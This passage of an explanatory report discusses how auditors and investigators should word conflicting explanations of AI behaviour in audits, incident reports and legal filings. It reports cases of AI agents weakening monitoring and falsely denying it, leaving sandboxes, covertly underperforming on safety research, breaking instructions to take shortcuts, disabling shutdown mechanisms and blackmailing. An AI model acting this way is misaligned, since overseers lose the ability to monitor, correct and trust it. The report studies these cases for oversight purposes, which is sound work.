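| For 1, against 2 | Reader B output "tidying", as it did for 20 of 100 concealing test models and 50 of 100 others. |
| For 2, against 1 | Reader A output "concealment", as it did for 60 of 100 concealing test models and 30 of 100 others. |
| Combined | Both outputs occurred together in 12 concealing models and 15 others, which favours neither explanation (ratio 0.8, 95% interval 0.4 to 1.6). |
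| Settings | With concealing models trained more realistically, the 12 falls to 6, which favours explanation 1. |
| Tried | Reruns without the cleanup sentences. Either explanation predicts fewer deletions, since an agent with something to hide could use the request as cover. |
| What would settle it | Reruns with and without a record of the agent's own mistakes in the file. More deletions with the record would support explanation 2. |
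| Decision | Under either explanation, stop the agent deleting logs and remove the cleanup sentences. Under explanation 2, also search its past work for concealment before using it elsewhere. |

### A misleading version of the same results

A company that wanted to reassure its customers could write this instead:

> Interpretability analysis shows that the agent deleted the log file as part of routine cleanup. At the moment of deletion, its internal state was "tidying". When we removed the cleanup sentences, deletions fell from 40 in 100 to 12 in 100, which is consistent with this explanation. Appendix C contains results from an additional tool. We have removed the sentences and consider the matter closed.

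The numbers are correct, but the wording has several faults:

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Interpretability analysis shows" | The headline relies on one method. Reader B also outputs "tidying" for one in five concealing models, so it doesn't "show" anything by itself. |
| "its internal state was 'tidying'" | This presents a tool's output as a fact about the agent. |
| "consistent with this explanation" | The fall in deletions fits concealment too, so it gives this explanation little or no support. |
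| "Appendix C contains results from an additional tool" | The conflict is in an appendix, and the main text doesn't mention that the other tool disagreed. |
| "consider the matter closed" | Readers don't learn that an experiment could settle the question, or that the answer affects whether the agent is safe to use elsewhere. |

A critic of the company could make the same mistakes with reader A and announce that the agent had destroyed evidence.

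A result is "consistent with" any explanation that doesn't rule it out, but many readers will take the phrase to mean "supports". Auditors should instead say how much more often the result occurs under one explanation than under the other. If they don't know, they can write that the result doesn't distinguish between the two.

### How to word confidence

Intelligence analysts also have to report uncertain evidence to people who will act on it. According to the US National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language that it never explained. After that failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty. Directive ICD 203 put the requirement into practice in 2007.

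The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It tells analysts to identify and assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when a major judgement is uncertain. They should separate evidence from assumptions, explain what follows if an assumption is wrong, and name the signs that would change their judgement. If two agencies differ significantly, their customers should hear about it. Analysts who express a likelihood must use a fixed set of terms:

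| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

In the log-file case, auditors who began with a 50% probability of concealment would end at 44%, one point inside the range for "unlikely". Across the ratio's interval of 0.4 to 1.6, the result runs from 29% ("unlikely") to 62% ("likely"). Auditors who began at 10% would end at 8%, which is "very unlikely". A single term would therefore reflect the starting probability more than the evidence, so the report should state the starting probability and the range of results.

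Likelihood also differs from confidence, which concerns how good the evidence is. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that concealment is likely" could mean that concealment is improbable or that the evidence is thin. The auditors could instead write: "If concealment was as likely as not before our analysis, its probability is now about 29% to 62%. We have low confidence in this estimate because we don't know which test models resemble the agent."

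Under the standard, analysts should put a clear main message first rather than just list alternatives, and they shouldn't avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An audit can meet both demands even when the evidence is balanced. Its main message could be that nobody yet knows whether the agent was tidying or hiding something, and that the agent shouldn't delete logs in the meantime.

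A recent dispute shows why the range matters. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the developer's report on how it tested the model), Anthropic said it believed that internal use of the model had not doubled the pace of its AI research. Doubling would have crossed a threshold in the company's safety policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that the point estimate was 1.88 times, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 refits of the data gave 2 or more. If the refits are a fair guide to the probability, the chance that the speedup was below the threshold was about 68%. The ICD 203 term for that probability is "likely", which is much more informative than "we believe".

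Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) attaches a likelihood to many of its claims, which makes them easier to challenge. It rates as "very unlikely" the possibility that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Four narrower claims support this, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong conclusion, but only to the extent that they are independent, as with the two activation readers. A report that combines grades should explain how much the arguments overlap.

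### What audit cards ask for

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for the context readers need to interpret an AI audit. Auditors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They would also report who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

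The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each of these nine items. The average was 1.30 for limitations but only 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid the auditors. Even within Google DeepMind, the averages for four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. The scores measure how thorough the reporting is, not how good the audit was, so a report that admits nobody reviewed it and justifies this gets full marks for that item.

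None of the nine headings specifically covers conflicts between methods, so an auditor could fill in a thorough card for reader B without mentioning reader A. The weak scores for assumptions are a concern here because conflicts often depend on an assumption, such as which baseline to use or which test models resemble the real one. The format already includes an executive summary, which would be a good place for the statement of disagreement. It also includes the conditions under which the results would go out of date, and auditors could list the experiment that would settle the conflict among them.

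### How the UK AI Security Institute reported a clean result

*Investigating models for misalignment* describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of three Claude models, one of them a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. The testers simulated a coding agent inside an AI company, gave it safety research tasks, and looked for attempts at sabotage, but found none.

The models may have behaved well because they had no tendency to sabotage the research, because they recognised a test, or for some other reason. The institute therefore also checked whether the models could tell its tests from real use. It took tasks from its own staff's real use of Claude and ran them in the simulated environment. When asked, the models couldn't reliably tell these runs from the originals, so they weren't recognising the tests from the environment. But they could reliably tell the alignment tests from ordinary work,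 probably because of the tasks themselves.

The institute reports this next to the main result. It adds that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's method might miss such behavior. It also reports that two of the models frequently refused safety research tasks. A model can't sabotage a task it refuses, so readers need to know how many tasks each model attempted and how many it sabotaged.

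The published summary includes most of what a statement of disagreement needs, including what the institute plans to try next, but it leaves out what each explanation would mean for a company deciding whether to let these models do safety research. If the models behave well only when they recognise a test, the company can learn little from the clean result about how they would behave in its own work.

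### When internal evidence and behaviour point different ways

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Overview*, part of an online summary of the card, reports that the model improved on essentially all of about 30 safety measures in 2,300 test sessions. But *Section 4a*, from the same summary, reports that when the model misbehaved, interpretability tools regularly found internal signs of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation, even when its written reasoning showed none. Overall, the summary reports no coherent misaligned goals, but risks that are still not negligible.

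The internal signs and the written reasoning support different answers to whether a reader of the reasoning would notice the misbehaviour. A write-up should state this conflict directly, because readers may otherwise think the better test scores resolve it. The scores don't contradict the internal signs, because the scores measure how often the model misbehaved and the internal signs concern what happened when it did.

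The internal signs also have more than one explanation. The model may have acted to conceal something, or it may only have registered that its action looked like concealment. Karvonen and colleagues point out that analysts often take such readings after the model has acted, and that a representation of past deception could be very different from an intent to deceive. Auditors should therefore report whether they took each reading before or after the action, and how often the same sign appears when the model is doing nothing wrong.

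The card for Mythos 5.2 has a similar problem, although the evidence there comes from what the model wrote. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios in which the sandbox meant to confine the model was deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

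Better behaviour and better test recognition would both lower the rate. One check would be to compare scenarios where the model voiced suspicion with those where it didn't. If it broke out much less often in the suspicious ones, the 3.1% rate would be a poor estimate of how often it breaks out in real use. If the rates were similar, voiced suspicion probably wouldn't explain the fall, though unvoiced suspicion still might.

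Other wording in these cards is worth copying, with some care. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes the model's skill at controlling its written reasoning as "weak evidence" that it may be harder to monitor. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range for a higher risk tier. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and used simulated targets instead of people. Readers can see the score, the judgement and the reasons, but they can't tell whether Anthropic would also have called a reassuring score inconclusive. A plan written in advance would show this.

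The same executive summary describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. It says the model was aiming to complete the user's task "rather than pursuing any independent goal". That explanation is the same kind of claim as "the agent was tidying", and the evidence for it should be in the same paragraph. The analyses of the model's internals begin on page 127, under a heading about the reliability of the assessment. Using them as a check on the behavioural results is reasonable, given the doubts about what activation readers can show about causes. But if a check conflicts with the main result, the executive summary should mention the conflict.

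### What Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to prepare technical documentation before they put the system on the market. Annex IV lists the contents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, includes the annex in full. Its wording did not change in 2026. These points matter most for interpretability:

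| Point | What the provider must document | What it means for conflicting explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 2(b) | The general logic of the system and its algorithms, and the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions | A description of the design may be enough. The text doesn't ask for a circuit or for the cause of a particular output. |
| 2(e) | An assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | If deployers receive an attribution tool, its instability is relevant to the assessment. |
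| 2(g) | Testing procedures, metrics, test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed | If the provider used interpretability methods to test the system, results that disagree probably belong here too. |
| 3 | Capabilities, limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes | An unexplained failure is a limitation even if nobody agrees on its cause. |

The amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 moved the start of the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most high-risk systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Smaller companies may provide the Annex IV information in simplified form.

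Mahale calls interpretability research the obvious source of evidence for the "general logic" requirement and concludes that unstable circuits can't supply it. The finding about circuits is sound, but the requirement is broader than Mahale's conclusion suggests. A lender could probably describe a credit model's general logic without identifying which layers a circuit occupies, by explaining the model's inputs, what it optimises and how it turns a score into a decision.

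A provider that includes an unstable explanation has to say that it is unstable. The Act requires the documentation to give authorities the information they need to assess compliance, in a clear and comprehensive form. A filing that attributes a decision to a model's early layers, and omits equally defensible analyses that attribute it to the late layers, is clear but hardly comprehensive. The provider could include both and say that they conflict, but then it couldn't rely on either one to prove that the system is safe. No authority can enforce these duties yet, so this reading of the Act is untested.

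How closely the conflict is examined will depend on who checks the file. Some systems need approval from a notified body, an outside organisation that can demand further evidence or tests, run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it, and get access to the trained model as a last resort. Such a body could ask a provider to rerun an explanation with a different baseline. Other providers assess their own systems, so nobody outside the company has to question the explanation before the system goes on sale.

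### Whether a filing should state its modal share

Mahale ends the proposed protocol with the strict rule that a filing "has not been audited" if its modal share can't be stated. The figure would help readers. Anyone told that 41% of specifications support a claim will want to know what the other 59% support.

Mahale's claims sorted circuits into three sizes, so a provider might try to create agreement by moving the boundaries between sizes. When Mahale moved the boundaries, including with ten size classes instead of three, the flip rate stayed between 70% and 77%.

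A provider can raise a claim's modal share by making the claim vaguer, since the simplest claims in Mahale's study had the highest modal share. In the log-file case, every specification that identifies either the cleanup sentences or the warning supports the claim "something in the prompt caused the deletion". This claim has a modal share of 20/24, or 83%, which passes Mahale's loosest threshold, but it is useless to anyone who has to decide which sentence to remove.

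The modal share means little when there are only a few methods. Two activation readers that disagree have a modal share of 50%, whether each has a long record of accuracy or neither has ever been tested. Readers can learn much more from the methods' results on test models.

Filings should state the modal share, but regulators shouldn't use it as a pass mark. A statement of disagreement should give it alongside the settings, the exact wording of the claim, and the most common rival claim. In Mahale's study, the two leading claims contradicted each other, which a reader couldn't learn from the 41% modal share alone.

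### One explanation or all of them

Some people will argue that readers need one explanation, chosen for a stated purpose. An operator who only wants to know which line of the log-file prompt to cut doesn't need three other sets of numbers. As with the method log, a long list can also lead readers to give weak explanations too much weight. ICD 203's requirement for a clear main message supports this view.

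The argument for showing every explanation is that whoever chooses the explanation can also choose the purpose, just as the lender in the earlier example could choose its ranking rule. A reader who sees only one explanation can't judge whether the choice was fair.

Showing readers a conflict doesn't guarantee that they will handle it well. Many participants in the user study by Krishna and colleagues resorted to intuition or a general preference for one method. These participants worked with data, so managers and regulators may find it even harder to choose. The study gave participants attributions without explaining what each method measured or how it had performed in tests, so it doesn't show how people would respond if they had that information.

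How an auditor should present conflicting explanations depends on why they differ. If they answer different questions, the auditor can lead with the one that fits the reader's purpose, provided the plan specified that purpose before anyone saw the results. The auditor should still report that the other questions have different answers. If the explanations answer the same question and the conflict is unresolved, as with "tidying" and "concealment", the auditor should present both on the first page rather than choose for the reader.

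The auditor can group the 24 specifications by the statement they support, lead with the explanations that would change the decision, and put the rest in the method log. People affected by a decision need at least the explanations that reveal a possible breach of their rights, even if another explanation is simpler.

### When every explanation leads to the same decision

An auditor doesn't always have to settle a conflict before making a recommendation. The decisions in the log-file case depend on it to different degrees:

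| Decision | If the agent was tidying | If the agent was hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| Let it delete logs? | No | No |
| Keep the cleanup sentences? | No | No |
| Use it for other jobs? | Yes, with clearer prompts | Not before a search of its past work |

For the first two decisions, the auditor should recommend action now and state that the recommendation holds under both explanations. Waiting for more evidence would only leave the agent free to delete more logs. But the auditor should first ask whether a third explanation is plausible. If a faulty script had issued the delete command in the agent's name, neither measure would prevent another deletion.

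For the third decision, the explanations lead to different answers, but the probabilities may still be enough to decide. Suppose keeping the agent out of other jobs costs the company $20,000, and using an agent that conceals its actions would cost $200,000. Keeping it out is cheaper on average if the probability of concealment is above 10%. Auditors who began at 50% have a range of 29% to 62%, so the company should keep the agent out, even though nobody knows why it deleted the file. Auditors who began at 10% have a range of about 4% to 15%, which includes the 10% threshold. Their decision depends on how the conflict is resolved, so the experiment with the recorded mistakes is probably worth its cost.

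When people agree on a decision, they can also find it harder to notice that the argument for it is weakening. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.2's greater capabilities weakened two of the supporting claims in its risk assessment, but regarded the conclusion as overdetermined, meaning that the remaining arguments were enough to support it. That may be right, and thezvi mostly agrees with the conclusion for now. The worry is that each new model is compared with the last one, so a company can dismiss one small change after another until little of the original argument remains. An auditor who relies on this reasoning should compare the evidence with the original case as well as the previous report, and say which of the remaining arguments would change the decision if it were lost too.

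The conflict should stay in the report even when it doesn't affect the recommendation. Concluding that the agent shouldn't delete logs doesn't show that it was only tidying, and another team may later use the same audit to decide whether to give the agent access to financial records.

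## Presenting an unresolved conflict in an incident report

An auditor can often delay a report until the analysts have finished, but the first report on an incident may be due within days, and the agent may still be running. The investigator is often the developer, who will look better under some explanations than others. The cause also matters more than in many audits because it determines which remedy will work.

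### Mistake or misalignment

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate AI misbehaviour, gives the example of a model that deletes code meant to oversee it. If the model was only confused, perhaps because it was trying to make a program respond faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model was trying to escape oversight, it would find a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive protection.

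The essay calls a harmful action a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knowingly went against the user's intent. In the invented log-file case, if the agent was tidying and didn't know the company needed the file, it made a mistake, and having a person approve each deletion should prevent a similar mistake. But if the agent was hiding something, it could mislead that person about what the file contained.

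A company that treats misalignment as a mistake leaves a dangerous agent in place with a weak safeguard, but if it announces misalignment and turns out to be wrong, people are less likely to believe the next warning.

The essay lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have benign explanations. These cases were chosen to show that such explanations are common, so they can't be used to estimate how common, and the list alone is not a reason for investigators to expect a mistake. Some of the explanations are also less benign than others. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, sometimes used methods its user would not have endorsed, apparently because its drive to finish the task outweighed the risk. If the model knew the user would object, that was misalignment by the essay's own definition, even though the model had no goal beyond the task.

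### OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened internal systems that monitor agents for misbehaviour. The incidents took place on 3 and 6 October, and in the second the agent falsely denied this to its user. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, notes that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected.

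According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". This account describes the agents' reasoning but doesn't explain why they took routine instructions as permission.

OpenAI offered more than one possible cause. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that it suggested "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too intent on finishing their tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that the models may not understand why monitoring matters, or may tend to evade it. OpenAI said it was testing for such a tendency and did not "yet have a satisfying explanation".

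OpenAI presented the competing causes better than most companies' incentives would lead one to expect. It named the most damaging explanation, left it open, and said how it would investigate. However, it called over-persistence "benign" before anyone had tested that explanation. An agent that knew its user wanted the monitor and removed it anyway to finish the job would be both over-persistent and misaligned. The false denial also needs its own explanation, because a misunderstanding about monitoring doesn't explain why the agent made a false statement about what it had done.

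Help Net Security reports that OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, resample how the agents continue from the same point, and probe the models' internal activations. The press accounts don't mention OpenAI saying which results would favour one cause over another, and an incident report should include that information.

Suppose agents receive 200 tasks in which a safety monitor gets in the way, and 200 matched tasks in which an ordinary component gets in the way just as much and the instructions protect it just as clearly. If the agents are only over-persistent, they should remove both at about the same rate. If they removed the monitor in 24 tasks and the ordinary component in 8, the difference would be 8 percentage points (95% interval about 3 to 13), which over-persistence alone would not explain. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI could have published a prediction of this kind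 with its list of tests.

Probing the activations alone is less likely to settle the question, because Karvonen and colleagues learned little about causes from activation readers in their experiments.

Without waiting to learn which explanation was correct, OpenAI instructed its automated reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to shut down any work that lacks adequate monitoring. These steps make sense under every explanation, but they are most likely to be sufficient if the agents made a mistake. If the agents tend to evade monitoring, OpenAI also has to expect them to look for ways around the reviewer.

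### Testing predictions on which the causes differ

The essay calls this kind of investigation model forensics. *Model Incrimination*, a paper that studies the same problem in six test environments, sets out a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's reasoning text to form hypotheses about why it acted, then test them, mainly by changing the environment and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The reasoning text can suggest a cause but not confirm one. Since nobody knows the true cause, *Model Incrimination* relies on independent experiments that point to the same conclusion.

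The essay illustrates the second step with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its work. The check blocked the save because the library already contained many errors. The model could either fix them all or use a workaround that violated its instructions. It used a workaround in 13% of runs, sometimes after remarking that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

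| Possible explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model was avoiding effort | With fewer errors to fix, it uses fewer workarounds | The rate fell smoothly |
| It wrongly believed it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the situation in the third person, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
| It knew the developer would disapprove | After a workaround, it chooses a narrow review that would miss the problem more often than after honest work | The researchers never saw this |

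The first two results suggest that the model took the shortcut deliberately, to save effort. The third was meant to show whether it also knew the developer would disapprove. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but they warned that they could easily be wrong. The model may have recognised the test, found it confusing, or known it was breaking the rules but been unwilling to hide it.

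A small sample can make the absence of hiding look like stronger evidence than it is. At a workaround rate of 13%, 100 runs produce about 13 workarounds. If the model hid none of them, the true rate of hiding could still be as high as 21% at the usual 95% confidence level. To bring that limit down to 5%, investigators would need 59 workarounds with none hidden, which would take about 450 runs. More runs wouldn't help if the model recognised the test every time. It is therefore safer for a report to say "We found no attempt to hide the workaround in 59 cases" than "the model did not know it was doing wrong".

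A later OpenAI report, published on 4 November 2026, shows how much further a developer can get with this approach. It describes how GPT-6 Astra sometimes did less work on safety research than it could have and didn't tell the user. Researchers gave the model matched coding tasks that differed only in whether the names and documentation described them as safety or capabilities research. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, Astra completed 10% of the hidden grading items on the safety version and 16% on the capabilities version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

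Possible causes of the gap included excessive caution and a strategic attempt to hold back safety research. If caution was the cause, telling the model to be careful should widen the gap, and it did, by 50%. When the researchers excluded all runs in which the reasoning text contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes Marcus Williams, who said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and that a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks "sketchy" but didn't want to refuse openly.

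The evidence supports caution as the model's motive but doesn't settle the matter. A model with another motive might also express ethical doubts, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't rule out motives missing from the reasoning text. It also investigated which part of training had produced the behaviour. Subtracting the effect of one training dataset from the finished model removed the gap, but other experiments did not show that this dataset alone was responsible. A report should treat the model's motive and the source of the behaviour in training as separate questions, because a developer might find the training data at fault and still not know what the model was trying to do.

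OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August, 76 days before it published the report. Many first reports will be due long before investigators can do this much work.

### When a later experiment changes the explanation

Early explanations can be wrong even when the facts are right. While solving maths problems, models had disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions not to. This looked like self-preservation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the behaviour disappeared.

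If the first report had described what the models did and listed self-preservation and confusion as untested explanations, later evidence would only have changed the status of each. A claim that self-preservation was the cause would have had to be retracted.

The newer explanation deserves the same scrutiny. Telling a model that shutdown comes first removes the ambiguity, but it also gives the model a stronger order, which might overcome a weak tendency towards self-preservation. Investigators could separate these effects by removing the conflict between the instructions without adding an order, for example by letting the model finish its problems before the shutdown arrives. They would also need a version in which the model still loses something by being shut down, since otherwise even a model with a tendency towards self-preservation would have no reason to resist.

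Reports should also state how much of the behaviour remains after the change. In another of the essay's cases, removing one instruction from a prompt cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The instruction had asked the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The instruction clearly mattered, but the remaining 18% still needs an explanation.

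### A report in stages

Investigators can meet a short deadline without guessing at the cause if they publish the report in stages. The first stage states what happened, who was affected, what the company has done to prevent more harm, and what it doesn't yet know. The second lists the candidate causes with the status of each. Later stages are dated revisions, added below the earlier text without replacing it.

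Here is how this could look in the log-file case, with invented dates and results:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 2 March: facts | The agent deleted a log file on 1 March. The company has stopped it deleting files and saved copies of the evidence. The agent's reasoning text mentions a full disk, but nobody has tested whether this was the cause. |
| 10 March: candidate causes | **Cleanup sentences:** supported. Without them, deletions fell from 40 to 12 in 100 reruns. |
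| | **Disk-full warning:** unresolved. Without it, deletions fell to 31, which could be chance. |
| | **Tidying or hiding something:** unresolved. Two activation readers disagree. |
| | **A faulty script acting in the agent's name:** ruled out by the server's records. |
| 24 March: revision | **Disk-full warning:** changed from unresolved to supported. In 440 new runs of each version, deletions fell from 176 to 136, a difference of 9 points (95% interval 3 to 15). |
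| | **Tidying or hiding something:** still unresolved. |

The second stage can use the same parts as the statement of disagreement in an audit. It should separate "untested" causes from "unresolved" ones, because readers will otherwise assume that someone has looked for evidence on the untested causes and found it balanced. For each unresolved cause, the investigators should name the next test and the result that would change the cause's status. They should register those predictions before running the test, as in staged preregistration.

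Keeping the earlier text lets readers see whether the explanation changed because of new evidence or after public criticism. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated change log. In one entry, dated 22 September 2026, the company corrected some health scores after finding an error in its test setup. But OpenAI removed an earlier plot from the card "to reduce confusion". An incident report should keep a superseded plot and mark it as out of date, since someone may already have relied on it.

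OpenAI has adopted some of this approach in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes the framework as a way to inform the public even before the company has investigated an incident. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the framework's rules have investigators record what is still unknown. They aim to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

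That exception matters because a dispute over a model's motives is likely to make a case complex, and a company could then delay reporting the facts while it looks for a cause. The framework would be stronger if the deadline applied to the facts in every case and only the explanation could come later. The framework also leaves the decision to publish with the company. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that any employee can flag an incident, but technical staff decide whether to disclose it.

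### What the reporting laws require

Companies also have legal deadlines, and these differ in whether they require a cause:

| Rule | First report due | Is a cause required? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No. The report gives the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model |
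| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No. The required description is similarly short |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and the most serious disruptions | In part. The provider must assess whether the system caused the harm, and then investigate |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes. The developer has to provide a root-cause analysis, but can add it after the first report |

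Neither American law requires a developer to choose an explanation before the deadline. The first stage of the report can supply the information both laws require, and California lets developers amend the report if they learn more. The EU AI Act also allows an incomplete first report. Its causation question is narrower than the one in this section, since a provider may be able to show that its system deleted a hospital's records without knowing why the model did it. The code of practice goes further and covers what contributed to the model's output, including its inputs and any failed safeguards. A developer could list candidate causes and the status of each, provided it doesn't present an unresolved one as the root cause.

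The cause can still affect whether a developer has to report. One type of incident covered by SB 53 is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This applies only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that decides its agent was merely confused may conclude that there was no deception to report. In OpenAI's October case, one agent weakened monitoring and then denied it. Whether this was deception under the law depends partly on the unresolved cause, and the incident would also have to meet the condition on catastrophic risk. When the cause is the only thing in doubt, it is safer to file the report and mark the cause as unresolved.

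Some incidents don't fit the legal categories. After OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own content, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the incident was not clearly either. Voluntary reports are therefore still useful, especially for behaviour that did little damage but might be a sign of a worse problem.

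### Dissent in air accident reports

Air accident investigators have long had to publish reports when the participants disagree. Their international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The country leading an investigation sends a draft of the final report to the other participating countries, which normally have 60 days to comment. The lead country must then either amend the report to include the substance of their comments or, if a commenting country wishes, append the comments. Appended comments are limited to specific technical points on which the countries could not agree.

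The crash of SilkAir Flight 185 in Indonesia in 1997 raised a question much like whether an AI's behavior was a mistake or misalignment. Indonesian investigators concluded that they could not determine the cause. American investigators who had taken part argued that the evidence pointed to deliberate action by a pilot. A reader who saw only the main conclusion would not have known that another qualified team had reached a more definite one.

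An AI developer could adopt the right of reply without waiting for a law. It could invite the company that used the agent, an outside auditor and any affected third party to comment on a draft, then print their unresolved objections in full in an appendix. The developer should not delay the first-stage facts to collect these comments. Limiting the objections to specific technical points would help keep the appendix from becoming a collection of press statements.

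The annex also separates investigation from blame, since the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent future accidents. This separation is harder to copy in AI incident reporting because a report may later become evidence in a lawsuit. A developer that expects this has a reason to avoid naming causes that imply fault.

The larger difference is independence. Annex 13 requires the investigating authority to be independent and gives participating countries the right to see the relevant evidence. An AI developer often chooses the investigators, controls the model and decides what outsiders may examine. An appended objection is much less useful if its writer had access only to the developer's summary. AI investigators do have one advantage over crash investigators, because they can rerun an agent hundreds of times if they have preserved what they need.

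### What to preserve

In the statement that introduced its framework, OpenAI said that sharing its findings lets others "test our explanations", as quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). Outsiders can do this only if the developer keeps the evidence and gives someone access to it. The essay on model forensics sets a minimum of the full message history and snapshots of the file system. Testing a rival explanation will usually take more:

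| What to preserve | Why a rival investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The full message history, including the reasoning text and any messages between agents | To find causes that the first investigators didn't consider |
| Snapshots of the files and server from before the action | To rerun the agent from the same starting point |
| The exact model version, its instructions and its settings | To avoid testing a different agent |
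| Responses from websites and other outside services | To show the agent the same information again |
| Records of alerts, approvals and human interventions | To check what the agent could have known, and whether someone else caused the action |
| The method log | To see which explanations the investigators tested, dropped or never tried |

Outside services are the hardest to reproduce because they may have changed since the incident. The essay suggests using a language model to simulate their responses. Investigators who do this should say which responses they simulated, because an agent may behave differently if it notices something odd.

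The developer should also keep the original model when it releases a corrected one, because retraining may remove both the behaviour and the chance to find out why it happened. Under the EU AI Act, a provider investigating a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

Urgent repairs can destroy evidence even when nobody intends to hide anything. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests were using an improvised message board on an internal server, and their activity caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server, which erased the message board. OpenAI says the board's wider implications were not yet understood. The team had to secure the server, but it could have copied the board before rebuilding.

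## Presenting an unresolved conflict in court

The evidence that investigators preserve after an incident may end up before a judge, with each side bringing its own experts. No court appears to have ruled yet on a conflict between interpretability methods, so the best guides are the general rules on expert evidence and earlier disputes about forensic software, especially programs that interpret mixed DNA samples.

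Suppose that in the invented log-file case, a contractor wrote the first cleanup sentence and the company wrote the second as part of its standing instructions. The company sues the contractor over the lost file. Each side has an expert, and neither expert makes a mistake. The contractor's expert removes one item at a time from the full prompt and finds that the first cleanup sentence had an effect of 0. The company's expert calculates Shapley values from an empty prompt and gives the same sentence 5 of the 14 points, more than the disk-full warning gets.

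### How expert evidence reaches an American jury

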